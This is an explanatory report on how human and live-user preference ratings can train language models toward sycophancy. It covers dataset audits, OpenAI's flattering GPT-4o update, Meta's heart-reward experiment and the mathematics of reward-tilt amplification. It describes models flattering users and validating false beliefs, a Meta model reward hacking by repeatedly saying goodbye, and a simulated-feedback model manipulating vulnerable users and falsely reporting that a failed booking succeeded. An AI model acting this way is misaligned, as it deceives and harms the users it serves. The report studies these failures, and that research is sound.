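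Ties, where both answers were equally agreeable, were the most common result in every dataset, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreement weak. The overall margin is a fair summary of the dataset, but it understates the signal a reward model might learn, because ties contain almost no information about whether raters like agreement. A reward model would have to learn that from the pairs that differ. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the 59% preference for the more agreeable answer in those pairs corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.36 under the Bradley-Terry model. That is close to the 0.37 estimated from ratings of approving and condemning chatbots, though the 0.36 includes agreement with users who were right.

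The count of inappropriate agreement excludes those users. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately in 10.9% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 8.8%. So when exactly one of the two answers agreed inappropriately, voters chose it about 55% of the time. The figure was 58% in HH-RLHF and 50% in Community Alignment. The audit comes closest to measuring reward tilt with these percentages, which imply a reward difference of 0.2 to 0.3 in the first two datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a reward model on the data, so they could not check whether one would learn this difference.

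Raters also tended to reject answers that made the opposite mistake of challenging a valid claim. When exactly one answer in a Chatbot Arena pair did this, voters rejected it 74% of the time. They seem to have disliked unwarranted challenges much more than they liked unwarranted agreement. In HH-RLHF, the two preferences were about equally strong, and crowdworkers rejected the unwarranted challenge 59% of the time.

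### When the user was wrong

If raters wanted flattery for its own sake, they should favour agreement whether or not the user was right. Agreement margins differ a great deal between datasets when the pairs are split by the validity and subject of the user's claims, as this selection shows.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
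| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the simple claim that human feedback trains models to flatter. HH-RLHF and Community Alignment fit this conclusion fairly well. Chatbot Arena does not, because its largest margin for agreement in the table is on invalid claims about morals or relationships.

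That row covers conversations that involve morals or relationships and include at least one invalid claim, but the invalid claim may be about another subject. A conversation can touch on several subjects, and the grader gives it the worst validity label of any claim the user makes. If a user describes a quarrel fairly but gets a point of law wrong, the conversation still falls in that row.

Some rows may also rest on few comparisons, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues report any group with more than 100. With 100 pairs, half of them ties, chance alone could move a margin by about 14 points in either direction. Chatbot Arena's +23.4 is outside that range, but Community Alignment's −2.3 might not differ from zero, so it is weak evidence that its annotators penalise misplaced agreement.

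The margin also varied with the user's openness to criticism. The grader rated openness as low if users seemed to want validation, sounded defensive or treated the matter as settled, and high if they invited criticism. On valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the margin was +21.8 for users with low openness and +13.4 for those with high openness. On invalid claims from users with high openness, it was −3.5, so these users slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. The pattern is easy to understand because Chatbot Arena users vote on the answers to their own messages, and those who signal that they want support then vote for the answer that gives it.

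High stakes did not make Chatbot Arena voters more cautious. The margin there rose from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones. It fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF and stayed near zero in Community Alignment.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could learn a general link between agreement and reward from many valid claims, and then apply it to invalid ones. This could happen even if the dataset rewards agreement only with users who are right. A reward model can tell justified agreement from unjustified agreement only if it can recognise false claims, and results on the hardest misconceptions in Sharma and colleagues' test suggest that this ability is limited.

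### Trusting the graders

All of these margins rely on language models to grade how agreeable an answer is and whether the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash Preview as their main grader and repeated the overall analysis with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The margin stayed positive in every dataset with every grader, ranging from 7.1 to 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, from 8.6 to 10.2 in Chatbot Arena and from 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment. The margin was larger in Chatbot Arena than in HH-RLHF when Claude was the grader, so the order of those two datasets is not reliable.

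The graders agreed much less about individual answers. Any two graders agreed on which answer in a pair was more validating, or that the two tied, for only 54% to 61% of pairs. The main grader found inappropriate agreement in 42% of answers, while the other two found it in 31% and 32%. Random errors of this kind usually pull a margin towards zero, so the true preference may be somewhat stronger than reported.

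Errors the graders share are harder to deal with. If all three models treat the same false claim as true, they will label it valid when a user repeats it and count agreement with that user as appropriate. The overall margin would not change, but the rows for valid claims would include some sycophancy.

The margin can also reflect differences in answer quality, because it compares preferred and rejected answers without adjusting for length, detail or accuracy. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different models. Voters who care only about good writing will produce a positive margin if the model that writes better also tends to agree more. But if the better model corrects people more often, its other strengths could hide a real preference for agreement.

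Sharma and colleagues' regression gives a rough idea of how much this matters, because it adjusted for many such features in HH-RLHF. After adjustment, an answer that matched the user's beliefs had at most a 56% chance of being preferred, while the unadjusted figure for the more agreeable answer in the same dataset is 59%. The two teams measured agreement differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but quality probably explains only part of the preference.

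### What raters were asked to do

Raters worked under different conditions in each dataset, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the contrast.

For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to select the more helpful reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say these workers judged replies as if they had written the requests themselves. Many probably had, as annotators did in the early Anthropic interface that Lambert reproduces. Chatbot Arena is an open site where voters ask their own questions and can vote for whichever answer they like. Researchers recruited Community Alignment's annotators to study how values differ, and those annotators may have weighed the values in an answer more deliberately.

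A personal stake in the conversation might explain why some raters prefer agreement. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' misconception test had no stake, and they usually chose the correction. Raters in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena probably judged replies to their own messages, yet on invalid claims about morals or relationships their margins were +3.4 and +23.4, respectively. The paid HH-RLHF workers may have had less at stake if they invented many of their requests for the job, whereas someone who takes a real quarrel to Chatbot Arena has more reason to want support. The instruction to choose the more helpful reply might also have made the HH-RLHF workers more critical. The audit can't separate these possibilities.

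The datasets also cover different subjects. Users' views of themselves came up in 37% of the Community Alignment examples, compared with 13% in HH-RLHF and 10% in Chatbot Arena, while factual claims were far more common in the other two. But neither subject matter nor language fully explains the difference in margins. The margins differ even among valid factual claims, and the margin in the English-language part of Community Alignment was only +0.7.

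Community Alignment differs from the other datasets partly because 70% of its answer pairs were tied for agreeableness, which left annotators few chances to show whether they preferred agreeable answers. Excluding the ties reduces the difference but doesn't eliminate it.

Results from Community Alignment's annotators in the United States suggest that its overall margin is also small because opposite preferences on different subjects partly cancel out. On invalid factual claims, these annotators chose the more agreeable of two answers 60% of the time, almost the same as on valid factual claims (59%). On contested claims about the user's own character or abilities, they chose the less agreeable answer 63% of the time. They also seem to have been no better than Chatbot Arena's voters at penalizing agreement with factual errors. These figures are imprecise; the one for valid factual claims comes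 from 852 comparisons, and the others come from a few hundred each.

Researchers could test how much instructions matter by giving the same pairs of answers to several groups of raters and changing only what they ask each group to judge. A natural comparison would be between Ouyang and colleagues' two sets of priorities, helpfulness first and truthfulness first. The difference between the groups' agreement margins would measure the effect of the instructions.

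### Labels that change when the answer doesn't

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that labels in preference data often don't record what raters actually prefer, although audits of the data assume they do. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

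To test this, they looked for pairs of judgments in which the same person had rated nearly the same thing. They found 683 such pairs in PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers out of 100, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was, the share was 36%. One annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

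In 44 of the inconsistent cases from PRISM, the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. Someone who greeted a chatbot with "Hello" scored the same polite reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases, the content gave the person no real basis for a preference. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the next.

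Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether raters favour agreement, so these findings do not show that they do. Purely random labels would make any such preference look weaker than it is. If a fifth of all labels were coin flips, an observed 59% preference for the more agreeable answer would mean a preference of about 61% in the remaining labels. Scores may also be less stable than pairwise choices, since someone who scores generously one day and harshly the next could still rank two answers the same way.

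Unstable labels do not always cancel out, however. In PluriHarms, less consistent raters judged requests to be less harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Excluding the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues could not predict who would be inconsistent from demographics, ideology or psychological traits, so a company would struggle to screen such people out in advance. If inconsistent raters also tended to prefer agreement, they would distort preference data in a way that collecting more labels could not fix, but nobody has yet looked for this link in these datasets.

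A rater's temporary state could have the same effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. In one of their illustrations, strained raters provide 20% of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a particular kind of answer. This shifts an even split to 53 to 47 and adds about 0.12 to the reward difference.

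There is no data from preference raters to support this hypothesis. The evidence that annotation work causes lasting strain comes mainly from content moderators, who see violent and abusive material all day. The most direct test would check whether annotators choose validating answers more often as they spend longer with distressing material. It would need records of what each annotator had seen and when, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that outside researchers have no access to them.

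## What happens when users' live ratings are used in training?

Live ratings seem to push an assistant towards flattery, or at least a more positive tone. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update whose training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Meta trained a model to earn heart reactions and got up to 28% more of them. But OpenAI changed several things at once, and Meta measured tone more closely than agreement, so neither case shows how much live ratings alone increase agreement with users who are wrong.

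### What a thumbs-up records

Suppose the user with the cold gets the persuasive script for the doctor and clicks the thumbs-up. The click records that the user liked one answer to their own question. It doesn't show whether they would have preferred a correction, because they never saw one. They also click before the doctor refuses the prescription. An annotator asked to compare the script with a correction would at least see both.

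Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings appeal to developers largely because they are free, but they don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula, which requires two answers to the same prompt. A developer can instead train a classifier to predict how likely an answer is to get a positive reaction, and use that probability as a reward. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) skips the classifier and trains the assistant directly on a set of liked answers and a set of disliked ones.

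Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of messages, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The hearts cluster in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, and users often give one as they say goodbye. When Han and colleagues trained a classifier on this data, they counted every message without a heart as a negative example, whether the user was contented or annoyed.

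Live ratings can also teach a model to treat users differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) points out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will score its answer. Training on those scores can therefore only teach it what pleases annotators on average. But a user's messages reveal opinions, moods and needs, and training can link these cues to the responses that earn a thumbs-up from that kind of person. Annotators who hold the conversation themselves reveal the same cues.

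### The GPT-4o update

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that for the April 2025 update, engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back each day.

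The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off. OpenAI confirms in its post-mortem that some expert testers had misgivings, and that it launched the update anyway because users who tried it liked it. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

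OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of unearned praise. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

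Users approved the update in testing, but user complaints later forced OpenAI to withdraw it. One reason may be that people can enjoy a single compliment but find it irritating to get one in every reply. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, whose tastes may have differed from the small test group's.

### How much did the thumbs contribute?

OpenAI published its post-mortem on 2 May, within days of the rollback, and called its explanation an "early assessment". The post-mortem mixes facts about the update with guesses about causes.

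| Point | How firmly OpenAI put it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Stated as fact |
| The same update changed memory and used fresher data | Stated as fact |
| No pre-launch evaluation specifically tracked sycophancy | Stated as fact |
| Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check | "We believe" |
| User feedback amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable answers | "Likely" |
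| Memory made sycophancy worse | Seen "in some cases", with no evidence of a broad effect |
| Fresher data contributed | "May have played a part", with no mechanism offered |

Adding a new reward can weaken an existing one, even if the existing one is unchanged, by reducing its share of the total. As a made-up example, suppose the main reward scores a correction 0.3 higher than a flattering answer, while a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores the flattering answer 1.0 higher. The flattering answer wins once the ratings reward carries more than about 23% of the total weight. OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't give the real weights.

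Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite about the cause. They report that OpenAI teams examined what had gone into HH and found that they had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked.

However, the thumbs reward was probably not the only cause, because the late March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and these included the March version. The post-mortem describes the thumbs reward as new in April, so the March version's flattery presumably came at least partly from something else. User ratings may still have contributed to it. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs as one of the signals the company uses to teach its models.

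The most direct test would be to train the April update with and without the thumbs reward, change nothing else, and count how often each version endorses a user's mistake. OpenAI assessed the changes separately before combining them, and each looked beneficial. But the launch process didn't include a sycophancy evaluation, so those assessments were unlikely to show which change caused the sycophancy.

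OpenAI's promises were more specific about launch decisions than about ratings. It said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

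OpenAI admitted in its first statement that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback", and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a comment from a Reddit question-and-answer session that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when using feedback. But long-term satisfaction is hard to measure, and return visits would be a poor substitute, since HH's test users came back more often.

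Ratings also influence ChatGPT through A/B tests. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that choosing updates this way implicitly optimises models for keeping users. Its author counted five announced updates to ChatGPT in October 2025 alone, so this selection can happen often.

Han and colleagues suggest using Meta's heart classifier before launch to block releases that it predicts would earn fewer hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. Across ten model versions, the classifier's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions in live tests.

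### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o and kept it available until 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) says some Plus and Pro subscribers wanted more time to move their creative work to a new model, and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

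The campaign is good evidence that some people strongly prefer a warmer assistant, but the campaigners were self-selected. By January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That is about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users (Fortune, 2026). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report hundreds of millions of daily users, which would make it at least 200,000. The small share doesn't show that everyone else preferred the newer models' answers, since using GPT-4o meant switching away from the default.

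It is also hard to tell how much of the demand was for agreement. One user quoted by Fortune wrote that any model could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. Someone that attached might miss GPT-4o even if its replacement agreed with them just as often. An informal website let people choose between unlabelled answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*, a slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5. These people were also self-selected, since they chose both to take the test and to post their results.

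OpenAI says the complaints still directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gained a revised personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Soon afterwards, Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tangermann describes in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. He may have meant using those signals to train models, to help choose between models or to inform the staff who design them. OpenAI was similarly vague in a 2026 entry in its *Model Release Notes*, which said that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. That could mean training the model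 on thumbs ratings or having a product team read complaints.

### What Meta's hearts rewarded

Meta's experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of live ratings, because it compared models that differed only in how much weight those ratings had in training. Han and colleagues chose hearts as the rating partly because they predicted whether people would keep using the chatbot. New users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of their first-day messages had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up.

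The team trained its heart classifier on a million examples, a tenth of which had received hearts. It then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Separate reward models, trained on annotators' comparisons, scored helpfulness and safety. Those scores had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions, while the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
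|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions from live users | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts. Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The 9.7% increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. Even that interval may be too narrow, because it was calculated as if every prompt were independent, when one user can send many prompts and give many hearts.

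Training the assistant to get more heart reactions mostly changed its tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a friendlier voice did not significantly raise the rated quality of a reply, but a heart button encourages people to respond to warmth more than a question about quality does.

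The version with the most weight on hearts also began ending conversations needlessly. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often gave hearts when signing off. The model learned to say goodbye, and in one conversation it did so repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward by producing a feature that happens to accompany high reward. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, so training on a popular reaction doesn't necessarily produce an assistant that keeps people talking.

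None of these measures captures agreement, so they don't show whether a more cheerful model would correct users less often than the baseline did, but there are some reasons to suspect it would. The heart classifier was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so it did little to reward accuracy in training. It also sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, since users rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the data to fix this made little difference, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it. A correction may disappoint a user in much the same way as a refusal.

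### Approval before the consequences

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offer more direct evidence on whether users approve of misplaced validation. The team, half of them at Anthropic, analysed more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. An automated classifier looked for three risks: the assistant might distort a user's beliefs (for example, by confirming that strangers are watching them), replace their value judgements with its own (by declaring a partner toxic), or take over their actions (by scripting personal messages that the user sends word for word).

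Rated interactions with a moderate or severe level of any of these three risks received a thumbs-up more often than rated interactions did on average. The differences appear in a chart, without figures in the text. Of the three, the risk to beliefs is the closest to sycophancy. In a separate sample of ordinary Claude conversations, the assistant most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare.

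Ratings were well below average, however, when the transcript suggested that a user had already acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs. Users often expressed regret in these transcripts, and some who had sent a message drafted by Claude came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. But when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, ratings stayed above average, presumably because the users still thought it was true. Asking for ratings a week later might therefore catch more regretted messages, but it would do little about false beliefs that users still hold.

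The comparison with the average is imperfect because problems unrelated to flattery, such as a failed coding task, can lower the average. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so such problems are less likely to explain the whole difference. But no user rated two answers to the same message, so the data can't show that users would have rejected a more careful reply.

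Anthropic's preference model did not show the same tendency. To test it, Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited a risky answer, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, then picked the best from sets of increasing size. The share of risky answers among its picks did not change substantially as the sets grew.

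In some individual cases, the preference model did score the risky answer higher. One user, who was overwhelmed by deadlines and chores and hadn't eaten by 1pm, asked the assistant to "just decide for me". A list of direct orders scored 0.84, while similar advice that left the decision to the user scored −0.14.

Calling the direct orders risky is debatable, and the label covers much more than agreement. In another case, a user was having second thoughts about texting a roommate over late bills. The answer labelled risky disagreed with the user's hesitation and told them to send the message, which may have been good advice. It scored 1.03, against 0.63 for the alternative. The grader, Claude Opus 4.5, also sometimes distinguished between answers with identical advice only because one added a phrase such as "you know best". The preference model could therefore reward or penalize flattery even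 if this test gives a neutral result.

The preference model may have avoided a bias that training on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have introduced, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The ratings came from different users' real conversations, whereas the preference model compared answers to the same invented prompts. Sharma and colleagues warn of bad incentives "if such feedback is used to train preference models", which doesn't establish whether Anthropic trains on these ratings.

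### When only a few users reward bad answers

Average ratings can also hide what happens to a small group. Williams and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In therapy-like chats, these users described temptations such as drugs or theft. A "gameable" minority gave a thumbs-up to answers that encouraged them to give in, while the rest rewarded sound advice.

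Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged them and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It used cues in each user's background to tell the two groups apart. The simulated backgrounds originally implied that gameable users were gullible or overdependent, but the same thing happened when Williams and colleagues removed that hint.

Standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks did not reveal the problem when 2% of users were gameable, as the model's scores were no different from before training. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to stop the behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. In another scenario, the assistant's ticket-booking tool failed out of the user's sight, and the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered out conversations that a second model judged harmful, the assistant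 learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Williams and colleagues chose how the simulated users would rate responses, so their experiment shows how training responds to such ratings but doesn't measure how common they are. The thumbs data from Claude suggest that some real users approve of harmful validation. The share of vulnerable users could be well below 2% or well above it. OpenAI estimated after GPT-5's release that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also cite studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

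In training, a group's share of the ratings matters more than its share of users. If 2% of users rated answers five times as often as everyone else, they would supply about 9% of the ratings. Memory carries cues over from earlier conversations, which could make it easier for a model to treat such users differently.

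## How can a small tilt in ratings become a strong tendency in the model?

Preference training multiplies the odds of whichever kind of answer scores higher. If raters choose agreement in 59% of comparisons, the trained model may agree much more often than 59% of the time. Likewise, a slight lean towards correction produces a model that corrects people more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira and colleagues, sets out the mathematics and tests it on public reward models, which scored correction higher on most of the questions.

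### From 59% of comparisons to 72% of answers

Suppose that before preference training, a model agrees with a certain false belief in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the other 70%. Suppose also that raters prefer the agreeing answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the correcting one in 24.9%, the same rates at which the more agreeable answer won and lost in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' audit of HH-RLHF. Excluding ties, the agreeing answer wins about 59% of comparisons.

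Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap that best fits these choices is ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.355. Training then reweights each answer by e^(s × r), where r is the answer's reward and s is the optimisation strength. This strength equals 1/β, where β is the penalty's weight.

At a strength of 5, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of e^(5 × 0.355), or about 5.9. They rise from 0.43 (30 to 70) to about 2.5, which raises the agreement share from 30% to about 72%. The table shows the share at other strengths, and when raters favour correction by the same amount.

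| Optimisation strength | Agreement share if raters favour agreement | Agreement share if raters favour correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 38% | 23% |
| 2 | 47% | 17% |
| 5 | 72% | 7% |
| 10 | 94% | 1% |

The penalty does not prevent the shift from 30% to 72% agreement because the shift raises the average reward by about 0.15, while the penalty at this strength is only about 0.07.

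The example illustrates the mechanism but can't be used to predict how a real model will behave. The HH-RLHF figures include many users who were right, and they count any difference in agreeableness, including that between a soft challenge and a strong one. The calculation also gives all agreeing answers one reward and all corrections another, slightly lower one.

The result also depends heavily on the starting share. At strength 5, the same gap would take a model from 1% agreement to 6%, or from 80% to 96%. A model that never endorsed the belief would never come to endorse it, because there would be nothing to multiply. Some models already side with users very often before preference training. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), after supervised fine-tuning alone, two small open models, OLMo 3 7B and SmolLM3 3B, took the user's stated position on matters of opinion 80% and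 92% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. These figures cover opinions rather than false beliefs, but a model that starts this high has little room to become more agreeable.

### When does optimisation increase agreement?

To state the general rule, Shapira and colleagues define an agreement indicator, A. For a prompt that conveys a false belief, A is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. A model's sycophancy is its average A over such prompts, so agreeing with users who are right does not count. For the idealised optimum, they prove that

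change in average A = Cov(A, e^(s × r)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the answers the starting model would write to a prompt. It is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger values of e^(s × r) than corrections do. Z is the average of e^(s × r) over all those answers and is always positive, so the covariance alone decides whether agreement rises or falls. Because A is either 0 or 1, the rule can also be written as

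change in agreement share = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting share of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(s × r) among agreeing and correcting answers. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model is evenly split and close to zero when it almost always does the same thing. A model that is confident of the facts whatever the user believes is therefore hard to shift.

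When optimisation is weak, the exponentials barely matter, and agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these averages the mean reward gap, and a positive gap is a reward tilt.

Stronger optimisation puts more weight on the highest-scoring answers, so a few high-scoring corrections can reverse a tilt towards agreement. In an example constructed by Shapira and colleagues, every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Agreeing answers therefore score 0.7 higher on average. Their share starts at 30% and rises to 34% at an optimisation strength of 0.5, but it falls to 29% at a strength of 1 and to 7% at a strength of 2.

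Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule, except that only the order of the scores matters:

change in average A = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

U is the proportion of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. In the worked example, every agreeing answer outscores every correction, but by only 0.355. Best-of-8 therefore returns an agreeing answer unless all eight samples are corrections, so it agrees about 94% of the time (1 − 0.7^8), and the rate would be the same if the gap were 0.001.

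That is the extreme case, because the rewards for real agreeing and correcting answers overlap. If both sets of rewards followed bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0.355 apart, best-of-8 would raise agreement from 30% to only about 41%. How much best-of-N amplifies a tilt therefore depends on the tilt's size relative to other variation in scores.

### Which comparisons create the tilt

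Optimisation can amplify a reward gap, but the gap has to come from the raters' choices. Comparing two persuasive scripts for getting antibiotics shows which script raters prefer, but not whether they prefer scripts to corrections. Only a pair with one agreeing answer and one correcting answer provides evidence about that.

Shapira and colleagues summarise these pairs with a mixed-pair bias statistic, B. For each mixed pair, take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average over the pairs that the starting model would produce:

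B = average of ln[P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred)]

Their proof shows that if raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data and flexibility, the mean reward gap equals B, so it is positive exactly when B is.

B can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons, because lopsided defeats count for much more than narrow wins. A 60% chance of winning adds 0.41 to the sum, while a 1% chance subtracts 4.6. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers to the antibiotics request are plausible scripts that beat a correction 60% of the time. The tenth suggests forging a prescription and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but B is about −0.09, so weak optimisation makes agreement less common. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any win rate below 100%.

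However, a negative B offers little reassurance when optimisation is strong. At a strength of 5, training on these rewards would almost eliminate the forged prescriptions, make the plausible scripts more common and raise total agreement from 30% to about 75%. A developer who checked only the average reward would expect agreement to fall.

Raters' choices may also form a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. In another of Shapira and colleagues' examples, raters usually prefer one agreeing answer to correction D, correction D to correction C, and correction C to the agreeing answer. B is 0.316 in this example, but the best-fitting reward model gives agreement a slightly lower average score than correction, with a gap of −0.066.

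They show that the reward gap must still be positive if B is large compared with the reward model's errors. For example, if all actual and predicted win rates on mixed pairs are between 20% and 80%, a B of 0.355 guarantees a positive gap as long as the predictions are off by less than about 5.7 percentage points on average.

B is defined for a single prompt, and a dataset-wide average can hide large differences between prompts. If half of all prompts had a gap of +1 and half had a gap of −0.29, the average would still be 0.355. At strength 5, agreement would rise from 30% to 98% on the first half and fall to 9% on the second. The overall share would be 54%, instead of the 72% produced by a gap of 0.355 on every prompt.

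The bias also favours whichever position the user holds. Raters could prefer responses that agree with the user both when the user supports a policy and when the user opposes it. Using equal numbers of prompts from each side would not cancel that preference, and a reward model could learn from both that agreement is good.

### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions that Sharma and colleagues had used to measure sycophancy. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer, for example that muscle can turn into fat if you stop exercising. In others, the user challenges the assistant's first answer.

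For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers by instructing a model either to support the user's position or to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The proportion was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar across question sets and reward models, and larger reward models were no better. On the other 60% to 70% of prompts, the correcting answers scored higher, and the theory predicts that weak optimisation will make the model less sycophantic there.

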